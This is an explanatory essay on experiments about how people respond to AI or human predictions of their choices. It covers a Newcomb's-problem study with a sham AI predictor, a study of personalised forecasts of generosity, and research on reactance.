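People who say that a predicted choice can be free might still choose differently if they believed they had been predicted. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 people in four studies, most of which used a small version of Newcomb's problem with real money. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and had put the $3 in Box B only if it expected them to take Box B alone. They told others that a random wheel or generator had determined what was in Box B.

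The AI made no predictions, and in the first study the program put $3 in the box for everyone. In a third study, people read about everyday situations instead of playing for money, and some read that human experts had made the prediction. The table gives the percentage who took one box, or made the equivalent choice in the everyday situations.

| What people believed | Study 1 | Study 2 | Everyday situations |
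|---|---|---|---|
| A random device decided | 26% | 15.3% | Not tested alone |
| Nobody predicted their choice | Not tested | Not tested | 10.6% |
| An AI predicted their choice | 41% | 42–45% | 26.7% |
| Human experts predicted their choice | Not tested | Not tested | 36.6% |

In one of the everyday situations, a phone company decided last week whether to offer you a cheaper plan, which it reserves for customers it expects to use little data. You won't hear the result until your next bill. Today it sends you a coupon for free extra data. Claiming the coupon can't affect the decision, but a person who thinks like a one-boxer will turn it down. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by the AI, so people don't think this way only about machines. Some said they objected to an AI making such judgments at all.

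People were about as likely to take one box whether or not the AI seemed to know them. In the second study, some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot, which asked about the last expensive thing they had bought and whether they believed in luck. It finished by describing their personality and claiming to know what they would do next. Of these participants, 42% took one box, compared with 45% of those who had no conversation.

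Naito and Shirado's explanation is that the AI led more people to treat their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. Participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, but guessed that it would be right about 62% of the time. With these payoffs, which favour one-boxing much less than Nozick's, taking one box earns more on average only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. At 62% accuracy, one-boxers would average $1.86 and two-boxers $2.14. One-boxers also did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than two-boxers did, so at least some of them must have had another reason for taking one box.

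Their comments suggest one. Several one-boxers wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected. One thought the AI had noticed their cautious personality, and so avoided the safe option. This is a poor way to outwit the predictor in this game, because if the AI had expected the participant to take both boxes, Box B would be empty and taking it alone would earn nothing. These people were trying to escape a prediction they had never seen, rather than go along with it.

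Participants' answers to questions about free will and determinism were also not associated with how many boxes they took, so Asimov's wish to show support for free will does not seem to be a common motive. One-boxers tended to know more about AI and to be more willing to take risks. The link with risk makes sense, because only one-boxers can go home with nothing.

Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing cost participants between 10.7% and 42.9% of what they could have earned. About 43% of participants gave up a sure $1, which lowered average earnings by 43 cents, from $4 if Box B was always full or from $1 if it was always empty. The calculation assumes that the contents of Box B did not depend on the choice, which was true here only because the AI was a sham. With a predictor that was right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxers would average $2.70 and two-boxers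 $1.30.

### Five rounds with the same predictor

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had "predicted". It always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the rest. The share who took one box stayed about the same in the first group and fell in the second. Still, 30.6% of the second group took one box in the final round, twice the rate among people who played once against the random generator.

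The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, even though it never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the group where accuracy rose, people may simply have been responding to the payoffs. A predictor that always predicts you will take both boxes always leaves Box B empty. Anyone who takes only Box B gets nothing, and after a few rounds many people will start taking the other box as well. The predictor then appears better at predicting than it was at the start, because it controls the money. An oracle that fills the boxes could build up part of its record this way.

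### A forecast of your own generosity

None of these participants knew the AI's prediction before choosing. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) showed people a genuine forecast of their own behaviour before they chose. Each of 754 people decided how much of 200 points, worth £2, to send to an anonymous stranger. The researchers had trained a program on about 15,700 earlier decisions of this kind. It used a participant's age, gender, education, religion and a few other facts to predict whether they would send up to 50 points, 51 to 100, or more than 100.

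In tests on earlier decisions kept out of its training, the program was right 61.71% of the time. The researchers told participants that this was 85.1% better than a random guess, which is correct, since guessing among three options succeeds a third of the time. But about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always predicting "between 51 and 100" would have been more accurate than the program.

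Gorny and colleagues expected people to move away from the forecast. In their model, people enjoy believing that they have free will and treat a choice that matches a forecast as evidence against it. Someone who would have sent 80 points therefore has a reason to send a different amount after reading a forecast of 80. The readers who thought Jill voted freely would presumably not feel this pressure, because they don't think being predictable makes anyone less free.

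On the whole, the forecasts did not drive people out of the predicted range. People who saw one ended up slightly further outside it on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Those who saw the program's forecast did give less, sending 31.5% of their points compared with 35.8% for those who saw none. Most of that change happened within the predicted range, so it did not make the forecasts wrong.

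Another result makes it doubtful that people were reacting to the forecast itself. Some participants read that a human expert had tried the program and decided whether to pass on its forecast. Those whose expert decided against it saw no forecast, yet they sent only about 29% on average, the lowest of any group. Their choices were also furthest from the ranges that the program had predicted for them without their knowledge. Gorny and colleagues suggest that these people felt badly treated and were less kind in return, which seems plausible but has little to do with resisting an oracle.

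### People who resist

Psychologists call the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened "reactance". Trinity College Dublin's *The 'Braveheart effect'* gives the example of a judge who tells jurors they have no choice but to disregard a piece of evidence, which can make the evidence influence them more. The same article suggests that people who are told what their personality type would choose may choose the opposite.

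Gorny and colleagues measured this tendency with a questionnaire. Among the 346 people who scored in the upper half of their group, those who saw a forecast ended up about 4 percentage points further below the predicted range than those who did not. People with lower scores showed no significant effect. This analysis was exploratory, and the main comparison before it had shown nothing clear. Giving less also let these participants keep more money, so it is hard to tell whether they were defying the forecast or using it as an excuse to be selfish.

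An older experiment avoids that difficulty because its choices cost nothing. According to Gorny and colleagues, T. E. Hannah, E. R. Hannah and B. Wattie gave people a personality test in 1975 and then asked them to choose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, they told participants that the test had predicted their remaining choices, and described its accuracy as low, medium or high. Participants told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low.

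The experiment deceived participants about the predictions and their accuracy, and paid them the same whatever they chose. It would take a stronger urge to be unpredictable to turn down a good job than to change your mind about a card design. Still, participants were more inclined to defy a predictor the better they believed it to be, which is a problem for anyone who wants to announce reliable forecasts.
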